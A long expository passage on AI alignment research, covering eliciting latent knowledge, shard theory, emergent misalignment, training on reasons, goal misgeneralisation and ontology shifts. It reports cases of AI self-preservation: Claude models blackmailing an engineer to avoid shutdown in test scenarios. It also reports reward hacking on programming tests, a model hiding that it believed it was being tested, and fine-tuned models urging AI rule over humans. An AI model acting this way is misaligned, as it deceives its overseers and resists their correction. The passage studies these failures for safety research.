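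So the designers train a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well on these cases. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and reports where the diamond is. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the cameras would believe.

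| What happens | What the cameras show | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer | Label a person would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes, wrongly |

If the training set contains only cases like the first two, both reporters get a perfect score. If it also includes cases like the third, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistaken labels.

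The position of a diamond and what a person would believe about it are both likely to be natural concepts that a model already has, so the natural abstraction hypothesis does not clearly favour the translator. The diamond's position is a plainer fact about the world, but the people who give the labels are also part of the world and behave in regular ways. An AI that predicts people well will therefore have some concept of what they would believe on seeing a given scene. For a language model, this is close to the main thing it learned, because it was trained to predict what people write.

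A rough calculation shows how little it then takes to tip the balance. Suppose a learner prefers the shortest total description of its labels, counting both the rule and a list of the cases that the rule gets wrong. It has 10,000 labelled cases, and in 100 of them a convincing picture fooled the labeller. The simulator has no exceptions to list. The translator has 100, and recording which ones takes about

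10,000 × H(0.01) ≈ 808 bits,

where H(0.01) ≈ 0.081 is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event that happens 1% of the time. So the learner will choose the translator only if its rule is at least 808 bits shorter. If the model already has both concepts, stored among a million features, then picking out either one takes only about 20 bits. Even two fooled labels, which take about 26 bits to record, would outweigh a difference of that size.

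More labels make things worse if the same kind of mistake recurs. With a million cases and the same error rate, the translator's list of exceptions grows to about 80,800 bits. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because neither rule predicts them and both must list them as exceptions. Real training doesn't minimise description length exactly, but it also tends to drop a rule that keeps getting labels wrong when a slightly different rule gets them right.

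Christiano and his co-authors considered many fixes, including giving the labellers better tools, penalising complicated reporters and penalising slow ones. For each, they described a situation in which training could still produce the simulator. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, where the predictor's model is so alien that translating it takes a very long program while simulating a person does not. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the translator is short and this worst case goes away. The designers would still have to make sure that training produced the translator, since a competing reporter may also be short.

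Experiments on real models have been moderately encouraging. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. Probes on the models' middle layers usually still tracked the right answer, so the models represented the truth even when they did not report it. On a standard measure of how well a classifier separates true from false, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap between questions the model answered truthfully and those it didn't, and 75% on questions harder than the ones the probe had learned from. But the researchers had planted the errors themselves and had correct labels for the probe, whereas in the vault the mistaken labels come from the people doing the training.

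Another approach needs no labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Nobody rates the descriptions, so training does not reward telling people what they expect to hear. It does not directly reward accuracy either, only text from which the second copy can rebuild the activity, so researchers confirmed the findings by other means.

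### Training on imperfect labels

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* describes the least demanding way to connect a goal to a concept. A model first learns to predict a great deal of data, and in doing so acquires a simple internal representation of human values. Designers then train it on examples or ratings of what people want. These reflect human values only roughly, but the model can fit them much more easily with a concept it already has than with a long list of the labellers' quirks, so training might settle on the concept despite the errors in the data.

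Attaching a goal to a concept inside a model works only if the model has the concept, the labels distinguish it from similar concepts, and no other concept that is equally easy for training to reach fits the labels better. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a capable model will also have the concept "what the raters approve of", which fits the raters' labels by definition. Reflective concepts such as corrigibility are especially hard to separate from rater approval, since human judgement partly decides where their boundaries lie. If training goes on too long, the model can also learn the raters' mistakes after it has learned the right concept.

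Wentworth gave this approach about a 10% chance of producing aligned AI if AI research carried on as it was. He gave the first step a 70% chance, which implies that if that step succeeds, the rest has about a one in seven chance of working.

### Letting drives form around a concept

Alex Turner's *A Shot at the Diamond-Alignment Problem* (2022) proposes a way to build an AI that wants to make diamonds. Diamonds stand in for something people would care about more, and were chosen because they are easy to define. The proposal relies on shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope. On this theory, a mind's values are many separate drives, or "shards", that learning has tied to certain situations. Reward strengthens whatever thoughts led up to it and isn't itself what the agent wants, so the drive that forms depends on which concepts were active when the reward arrived.

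Turner would first train a network on large amounts of general data until it has the concept of a diamond, then reward it for reaching and collecting real diamonds in many different settings. If the diamond concept is active each time the network decides to go towards a diamond, the reward strengthens the link between that concept and the decision. This link needs to form early, before the network understands its training well enough to think about the reward itself.

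People are the main evidence that crude rewards can attach a goal to a learned concept. Genes cannot point directly at a concept like "my daughter", which a brain learns only after birth, but they can supply crude rewards for warmth, faces and company. Parents still end up caring about the actual child, and most would refuse a pill that made them falsely believe she was well. The same process also produced a taste for sweetness that artificial sweeteners satisfy, so it does not always produce a goal about the real thing.

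What decides the outcome may be how active the rival concepts are. Suppose an AI's pull towards an object is

pull = w_D · D + w_S · S,

where D is the activity of "diamond", S is the activity of "looks like a diamond on camera", and both weights start at zero. In training, every real diamond also looks like one, and small corrections bring the pull towards it up to 1. If the two concepts are equally active, each supplies half of the pull. Suppose instead that S is twice as active as D. Each correction changes a weight in proportion to the activity behind it, so w_S grows twice as fast as w_D, and the weights end at 0.4 and 0.2. The camera concept now supplies 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 of the pull and the diamond only 0.2. A convincing fake attracts this AI 80% as strongly as a real diamond, so if a fake costs less than 80% as much effort, the AI will make fakes.

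Including fakes in training and giving no reward for them fixes this case, because only w_D = 1 and w_S = 0 fit both kinds of example. But someone has to recognise the fakes, perhaps with a laboratory test, and then "passes the laboratory test" fits every reward perfectly. No set of examples can separate the rewards from the process that gives them out. Turner answers that a young network may have no concept of that process when its drives form. This is doubtful for language models, because they are trained on a great deal of text about how people train AI systems before they receive any rewards.

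*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network whose drives split in this way. The network moves a cartoon mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese, which was always in or near the top right corner during training. Training attached the network's behaviour to both the cheese and the corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, depending on the situation.

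### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models provide more direct evidence about what training attaches to. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without saying so. Afterwards, on a selected set of open-ended questions about other subjects, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers recommended that AIs rule over humans.

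In a comparison run, the code had the same security holes, but the user had asked for it in order to teach a security class. This model did not become hostile, so the difference must come from what the code implied about the assistant's motives. The original training seems to have strengthened a general concept that explained the examples, something like "an assistant that harms people".

Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got the same effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters showed the effect. *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* (2025) describes the group's attempt to produce a model that was harmful only about medicine. They succeeded only by adding a penalty for changes in behaviour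 on other subjects. The general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one for the same size of change to the network, and small disturbances affected it less.

This is the best evidence so far for the mechanism in *Alignment By Default*. The examples were narrow, but the model already had a broader concept that explained them and was the easier fit. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers may have found that concept. Among the sparse features that grew stronger during training, one which they called a "toxic persona" had the largest influence on the bad behaviour. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to undo most of the damage. Shone and Dunlap also found that this kind of further training reuses functions that neurons already had.

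"Insecure code" would have been an accurate description of the examples, but the model attached its behaviour to a much wider concept that nobody had chosen. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the same problem in a model that learned to cheat on programming tests and also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned to cheat. The explanation given with an example can therefore matter as much as the example.

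### Teaching reasons along with behaviour

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to use this effect to produce good behaviour. Anthropic had found that, in fictional test scenarios, its Claude models would sometimes do things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

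The obvious remedy was to train it on tens of thousands of invented scenarios much like the tests, with responses in which the assistant behaves well. The results depended mostly on what the responses contained:

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests; the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios; the assistant also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
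| The same, scaled up | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice | 3 million | About 1% |

In the advice conversations, the AI is never in danger and takes no action, so they look much less like the tests than the other data does. They still worked about as well as 28 times as much test-like data. Data quality mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing this data, Claude rewrote each answer to match its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

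A model could score well on the tests just by learning to handle those scenarios, so Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. Training directly on scenarios like the tests did not improve audit results, while the model that learned from advice did better than the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

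One possible reason is that a refusal to commit blackmail fits many characters, including one that is merely careful about blackmail. A refusal with honest reasons fits fewer of them. The reasons would then narrow down the character in good training, as hidden motives did in the insecure code. This would also explain why training on bad examples generalizes so easily, since few well-meaning assistants would slip security holes into someone's program and keep quiet about it.

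The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and in another the gains persisted through later reinforcement learning. But the model gave different answers when asked "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in a test scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Such a model has a concept of Claude's values but has only partly adopted them as its own goals.

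Other evidence is mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits Kutasov's results, where only some methods generalised and the most obvious one did not. However, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

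The same training can also work on one model and hardly at all on another. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness and readiness to accept correction improved models across several kinds of alignment test. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one of OpenAI's open models but got much weaker effects on others. They suspected that their synthetic data was not good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve. Developers currently learn how broadly training has changed a model's behavior only by testing it afterwards in situations they did not train on.

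### Replacing the target of a search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search* (2022), Wentworth proposed a way to give an AI a target concept without relying on training to choose it. The proposal assumes that the AI represents the intended target, which could be human values or something more modest, such as what its user means. It also assumes that the AI contains a general-purpose search process, a part that takes a goal as input and looks for ways to achieve it. Designers would find both inside the network and set the search to aim at the concept.

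There is reason to expect a search with a replaceable target, because solving almost any hard problem involves setting smaller goals. Someone who wants to cook dinner needs onions, so they need to get to a shop, so they need their keys. A planner with separate machinery for each of these goals would be very inefficient. If the same machinery handles them all, it must have some way of taking in a new goal, which designers could also use to point the AI at a chosen concept. The labellers' mistakes would then no longer determine what the AI aims at, though they could return if the designers found the concept using a probe trained on labels.

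Parts of this picture exist in small networks. In the maze study, changing eleven channels of activity that track the position of the cheese partly controlled where the mouse went. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that a strong chess network represents its own best move two turns ahead. A probe could read off this move with 92% accuracy in positions that had one clear best line of play. The chess result is evidence of planning, and the maze result shows that a target can be editable. But neither network has a search that accepts arbitrary goals, and the mouse was still drawn to the corner.

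The method could fail if an AI's choices come from thousands of learned habits, each with its own slant, rather than from one central search. Replacing a target would then leave the habits in place. A general search might also exist but run mostly through the text that a model writes while it reasons. The target would then be easy to see because it would be in words, but models are relying on such text less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

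The form of the concept could also be an obstacle. A probe or neuron for "dishonest" is a detector that gives a reading when the model processes some text or situation, but a search needs a target that can rank outcomes before they happen. If designers connect the detector to the search, the AI will look for whatever plan gives the best reading. That plan may be very unlike any ordinary example of the concept, as the agents that wrote text for neurons showed.

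Retargeting requires a fuller understanding of networks than researchers have, and some of the largest teams no longer make that understanding their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability group moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable benefits. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards catching and explaining misbehaviour in current models. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main job, that fuller understanding may be more feasible than these teams judged, but finding a search process would still require knowing how hundreds of thousands of neurons work together.

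## Checking that the goal stays on its target

Even if designers tie an AI's choices to the same concept of a healthy town that people have, the goal can still stop matching its target in two ways. The AI may compare so many plans that it ends up choosing among cases where its concept and the human one differ. Or it may learn so much that it stops modelling the world in the terms that define its goal.

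### Searching for extremes

The earlier example of 10,000 plans for making a town healthy assumed that some misjudged plans would score highest. A fuller example shows when this happens. Suppose each plan has a real benefit between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The AI's learned measure of benefit is exactly right for 99% of plans. For the other 1%, the score is unrelated to the real benefit and can be anything from 0 to 200. The AI scores N random plans and carries out the highest-scoring one.

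Half of the misjudged plans, or 0.5% of all plans, score above 100, which no correctly judged plan can do. If the AI's list contains even one of these, a misjudged plan wins. The chance that the list contains none is 0.995^N, and in that case the winner is correctly judged with probability 0.99/0.995. So the chance that a misjudged plan wins is

1 − 0.995^N × (0.99 / 0.995)

| Plans compared (N) | Chance that the winner is misjudged | Winner's average score | Winner's average real benefit |
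|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5% | 94 | 89 |
| 100 | 40% | 121 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 180 | 50 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 198 | 50 |

Some searching helps a lot, and the real benefit peaks at about 91 when the AI compares around 20 plans. As it compares more, the benefit falls until the AI does no better than picking a plan at random. The score keeps rising throughout, so anyone who monitored only the score would miss the decline.

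A more accurate measure only postpones the problem. If the measure misjudged only 0.1% of plans, a misjudged plan would win 39% of the time among 1,000 plans, so a tenfold gain in accuracy lets the AI compare about ten times as many plans at the same risk. Limiting the size of the errors works much better. If misjudged plans could never score above 100, a misjudged plan would win only 1% of the time, however many plans the AI compared. The danger therefore depends on how far a misjudged plan can score above the best correctly judged plan, and a test on ordinary cases doesn't measure that.

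Real measures have errors of this kind. In the earlier example, barely noticeable noise made an image classifier label an apple as a toaster. Random noise rarely does this. Researchers find such adversarial inputs by repeatedly adjusting a picture in whichever direction raises the "toaster" score. This is a search over pictures, like the search over plans. Concept detectors inside language models have the same weakness, as the AI agents showed when they wrote passages for single neurons.

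### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal in training and then pursue it competently, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right end during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end as competently as before.

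Agents made this mistake less often when the researchers put the coin in random places in more of the training levels. A little variety can be enough. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent could find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins placed only in the rightmost fifth. But these researchers already knew that "coin" and "right end" were the two goals to separate. For a goal like health, designers would have to guess which other goals an agent might learn instead.

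An agent's success rate can make it seem to have learned a goal that it hasn't. In *CoinRun* (2023), researchers trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent picked up coins that happened to be on its way and ran past the others. It still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, which could be mistaken for partly learning the goal. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the trained agent's small lead may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

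Correct labels don't remove the ambiguity either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that an agent trained only on correct labels could learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, since both are optimal in training. In the earlier example of the diamond in the vault, mistaken labels favoured the reporter that predicts what people would believe. Without those mistakes, that reporter and the truthful one would do equally well in training. To favour the truthful one, the training set needs cases that fool the engineer, labelled by someone who knows the right answer.

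Researchers have begun to study whether an agent's training history predicts which goal it will pursue. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learn to go to one object, and some then learn to go to a different one in a second stage of training. The researchers then put two objects in the same level and count how often each agent chooses one over the other. The objects are simple shapes such as + and ×, so this work is a long way from goals about people.

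Language models also bring outside associations to a task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested an agent in small grid worlds. When the agent needed a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal, it succeeded every time. But goal-like objects affected its behavior even when they were useless. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because it has learned about games, and that its instructions don't always override this.

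### A corridor with an extra cell

The second way to lose the target is an ontology shift. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, it no longer has the terms its goal uses. Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings would avoid this, because the sensors stay the same. De Blanc rejected this solution because the readings are only a proxy for what designers want to happen in the world.

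De Blanc proposed translating the new model into the old one. Each state s of the new model gets a set of probabilities φ(t | s), one for each state t of the old model that it might correspond to. The old goal then gives a value to the new state:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t), summed over the old states t

De Blanc chose φ by pairing it with a second translation in the opposite direction and looking for the pair that let each model simulate the other most accurately. Translating a state, working out an action's effect in the other model and translating the result back should give about the same answer as working out the effect in the first model.

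The test case was an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table uses the best translation from ten runs of the search. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing in the third cell.

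| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal keeps its meaning because the agent can see when it is at the right end, whichever model it uses. The second becomes vague because the inner cells all look alike and the old model was wrong about how many there are.

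De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a limited number of hidden states, becomes impractical when there are many, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions never change.

### Diamonds made of something else

*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, illustrates the problem with an AI that should make as much diamond as possible. Suppose its programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. They build an AI that can consider only universes made of such atoms, and have it count the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

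The AI then sees the results of quantum experiments, which no simple universe of this kind would produce. The simplest explanation it can consider is a huge computer, made of indivisible atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what appears on the AI's camera. The AI would therefore try to increase the amount of diamond *outside* that computer. It would ignore the diamonds in our world, because its goal covers only diamonds made of indivisible carbon atoms.

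A person who wanted diamonds would react differently to learning about nuclei, deciding that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and offers no formula for it. According to the article, the problem will probably arise long before an AI discovers new physics, because a more efficient way of representing diamonds would be enough to cause it.

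Rebinding can require a choice that the old goal left open. For example, carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, so someone has to decide whether a diamond made of it counts. The definition in Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* allows any number of neutrons, so such a diamond would count, but only someone who knew about neutrons could have written that definition. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once people think of minds as made of parts, they have to decide how much to care about a mind that has only some of the parts.

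The AI could ask its programmers, but its concept of "programmer" may also be defined in the old terms. And if one answer would make its goal easier to achieve, the AI has a reason to influence what they say. Arbital suggests that the AI should treat the boundary as a fact about the past, which nothing it does can change.

A commenter on the article objected that the problem comes from writing the goal by hand. The commenter argued that an AI that learned what "programmer" means from experience could use the same ability to find programmers under a new theory of physics, as people do. This is a good objection for language models, which learn about diamonds and nuclei from the same text. But a correct belief about diamonds doesn't guarantee that the goal will follow it, and the commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem.

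### Water before and after H₂O

People used the concept of water for thousands of years before chemists worked out that water is H₂O. The discovery changed what people thought water was made of but had little effect on which things they called water.

The theorem about natural latents explains why a concept can survive like this. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two cupfuls from the same barrel. You can learn from either cupful that the barrel holds water, and that fact accounts for most of what the cupfuls have in common. A new theory has to explain why the cupfuls behave alike, so it must contain enough information to determine whether they are water, as "made of H₂O molecules" does. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the theorem to check whether their concepts are likely to carry over into theories nobody has thought of yet.

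Wentworth's earlier post *A Correspondence Theorem* makes a similar point about physical constants. If two separate sets of measurements give the same gravitational constant, any future theory that correctly predicts both sets must contain something that determines that number. The proof assumes that the scientist knows the true probabilities of the observations, an assumption Wentworth would like to remove.

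The theorem allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy, but its guarantee applies only where both theories make exactly the same predictions. Yet people usually adopt a new theory because it predicts something differently. Chemistry predicted that water could be split into two gases, and later physics allowed for heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron. Heavy water looks like ordinary water, but it boils at 101.4 °C and animals that drink nothing else eventually die, so the old concept of water doesn't settle whether heavy water counts.

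An AI that acts on a goal can also create the cases that the guarantee doesn't cover, because its actions can change the world in which the concept was natural. Suppose one in 10,000 samples that look like water fails a boiling test. Looking at a sample then leaves about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about the test result, so the two ways of recognising water are almost perfectly redundant. If an AI found heavy water, which fails the test, easier to make and produced it until it was half of everything that looked like water, looking would leave a full bit of uncertainty, the maximum for a yes-or-no question.

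*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* does not require two minds to make matching predictions. Each mind looks for the shortest description of the same pieces of data, divided into a part that all the pieces share and a part specific to each piece. If both find such a description, a short program can convert either mind's shared part into the other's. But both minds must have seen the same data, which the post calls its "most egregious simplification". An AI with new instruments will have seen a lot that people have not. Even models that agree on all the data so far can respond differently to new facts, according to *A Correspondence Theorem in the Maximum Entropy Framework*.

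### Does better prediction require different concepts?

A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argued that a powerful AI won't keep using human concepts. Our model of the world makes predictions with some error, and a powerful AI will aim for much less. The commenter believes that every model that is accurate enough is very different from ours, either built on simple but unfamiliar ideas or extremely complex. The AI could still understand human concepts, much as the adult in the earlier example understands a four-year-old's idea of Good and Evil people without using it.

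The commenter expects powerful AIs to model the world similarly to one another but differently from us. If so, finding that advanced models share concepts would be reassuring only if those concepts also matched human ones.

The argument's weak point is the inference from lower error to *different* concepts, because a model can also improve by adding detail underneath the concepts it has. Doctors in 1850 had a concept of measles that remained in use after the measles virus was discovered. They also considered dropsy, a swelling caused by excess fluid, a disease, but it turned out to be a symptom of several different heart, kidney and liver conditions. The goal of ridding the world of dropsy would therefore have needed reinterpreting, while the same goal for measles did not. The commenter may likewise be right about some human concerns and wrong about others, and the concept of flourishing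 seems more likely than that of pain to be split up as dropsy was.

The most extreme case is the AI mentioned earlier that models everything as quantum fields. To give it a goal directly, designers would have to specify the goal in those terms. A participant in the discussion described how training it instead could go wrong. Suppose trainers reward the AI for matching a philosopher's judgements, and it does so by predicting the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's room. After the philosopher leaves, the AI keeps following the sound waves in the air there, even though they no longer have anything to do with philosophy.

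The most obvious reply is that modeling everything at the quantum level takes too much computation. A full description of 300 quantum particles with two possible states each takes 2^300 numbers, about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer could represent such a state with far fewer parts, but a human body has more than 10^27 atoms. Any real AI therefore needs shortcuts, which Wentworth expects to be natural abstractions. Similarly, physicists who know relativity still solve most mechanics problems without it.

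Another participant replied that ordinary testing would catch the AI that follows the sound waves, because it would start giving wrong answers on anything produced after its training, and its developer would lose money until they fixed the problem. This probably holds for routine work. The first participant answered that the serious failures happen when nobody is there to judge the answer, and experimenters can't test how an AI behaves unsupervised while they are supervising it.

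Historically, successful theories have tended to survive as special cases of the theories that replaced them. At 1% of the speed of light, faster than any spacecraft has flown, Newton's formula for momentum differs from Einstein's by only 0.005%. The philosopher Heinz Post turned this pattern into a general principle that an acceptable new theory must account for the well-confirmed part of the old one. His favourite example was the periodic table, which kept its pattern when quantum mechanics replaced the underlying physics.

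In *On correspondence*, Hartmann (2002) reviewed a collection of essays that tested Post's principle against the history of science. He found a lot of continuity but no simple rule. For example, the word "mass" changed its meaning in relativity. Post admitted that quantum mechanics can't be strictly reduced to classical mechanics, and concluded that quantum mechanics must be incomplete.

Hartmann also separates theories that describe the same things from theories that share only terms, numbers or observations. For example, Niels Bohr's early model of the hydrogen atom and full quantum mechanics predict the same values for the light that hydrogen emits, but make very different assumptions about the atom. Most of the continuity Hartmann lists is of this second kind. That is enough for correct predictions, but a goal about the electrons in Bohr's model would have lost its target even though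 every prediction about the light stayed the same.

### Inspecting the concept again

Designers can look for the concept inside the model again after each stage of training, because an old probe may keep giving confident readings after the model has changed what it stores where the probe reads. Arbital suggests that repeating the search might work if programmers can keep up with the changes, or if most changes leave some levels of the model intact. To save effort, programmers could write a program that finds diamond by its structure, as something whose parts each join to four similar parts in a tetrahedron, and run it again after each change.

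Inspecting a model can confirm that it still has the right concept without revealing that it has stopped acting on that concept. *Technical Report* (2025) studied language model agents that spent an opening phase on one goal and then had to pursue another. At the end, the researchers asked each agent to state its goal. Agents with longer opening phases stated goals further from the assigned one, and this generally matched how far their behaviour had drifted. Without other pressure to drift, nearly all the agents that named a wrong goal described a mixture of the two goals.

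Asking the agent to state its goal was therefore a fairly good check in 2025, but it is less reliable with newer models. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), these models consistently identified the new goal when the opening phase ended, yet most still had trouble sticking to it. When the researchers reversed the goal partway through, GPT and Gemini models followed the new one much better than Qwen and Claude models. This drift happens within a single run, without further training, so inspections between stages of training would miss it.

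### Testing at the extremes

Designers can also set aside unusual cases that the model never trains on, but how they choose those cases matters. In the town example, suppose testers have time to examine 50 of the 10,000 plans. If they pick at random, they have only about a 40% chance of finding a misjudged plan. If they examine the 50 highest-scoring plans, nearly all will be misjudged, because about 50 plans have scores that no correctly judged plan can reach. They would then find the problem before the AI acted on it.

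This check works only if the testers can tell how good a plan actually is. Testers who see only the camera footage, for example, would not notice that a thief had replaced the diamond with a picture of it. The check also covers only the plans the AI can think of at the time. A more capable version may find plans that score even higher, for reasons no earlier test revealed. Designers would therefore have to repeat the test with each new version and give the testers' search at least as much computing power as the AI will use.

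### Comparing the goal before and after a change

The third check is to keep a copy of the old model, run both versions on the same cases and look at where their results differ. De Blanc's two translations provide a more systematic method. If you translate each of the five cells into the four-cell model and back, the end cells always return to themselves, the second and fourth cells do so 72% of the time, and the middle cell only 28%. So you can tell, before anyone has to act on a goal, that one about an end cell will keep its target and one about the middle cell usually won't.

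Small changes can add up, so designers should compare each version of the model with the original as well as with the previous version. If each update changes the verdict on a different 1% of cases, each version will differ little from the one before, but after 50 updates the model will disagree with the original on half of the cases. Comparing versions will still miss any mistake that both share, and it can't cover cases that the older model has no way to represent. For example, a model with no concept of neutrons can't represent the difference between carbon-12 and carbon-14.

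When the versions disagree, the new one is sometimes right. An AI that learns that a town's pipes contain lead should change its verdict on whether the town is healthy, and a designer who forced it back to the old verdict would make the AI worse. People have to decide which changes are corrections. They can do this for lead pipes because they already agree that lead is bad for health, but for heavy water or a new kind of mind, they would first have to decide what they meant by the concept.
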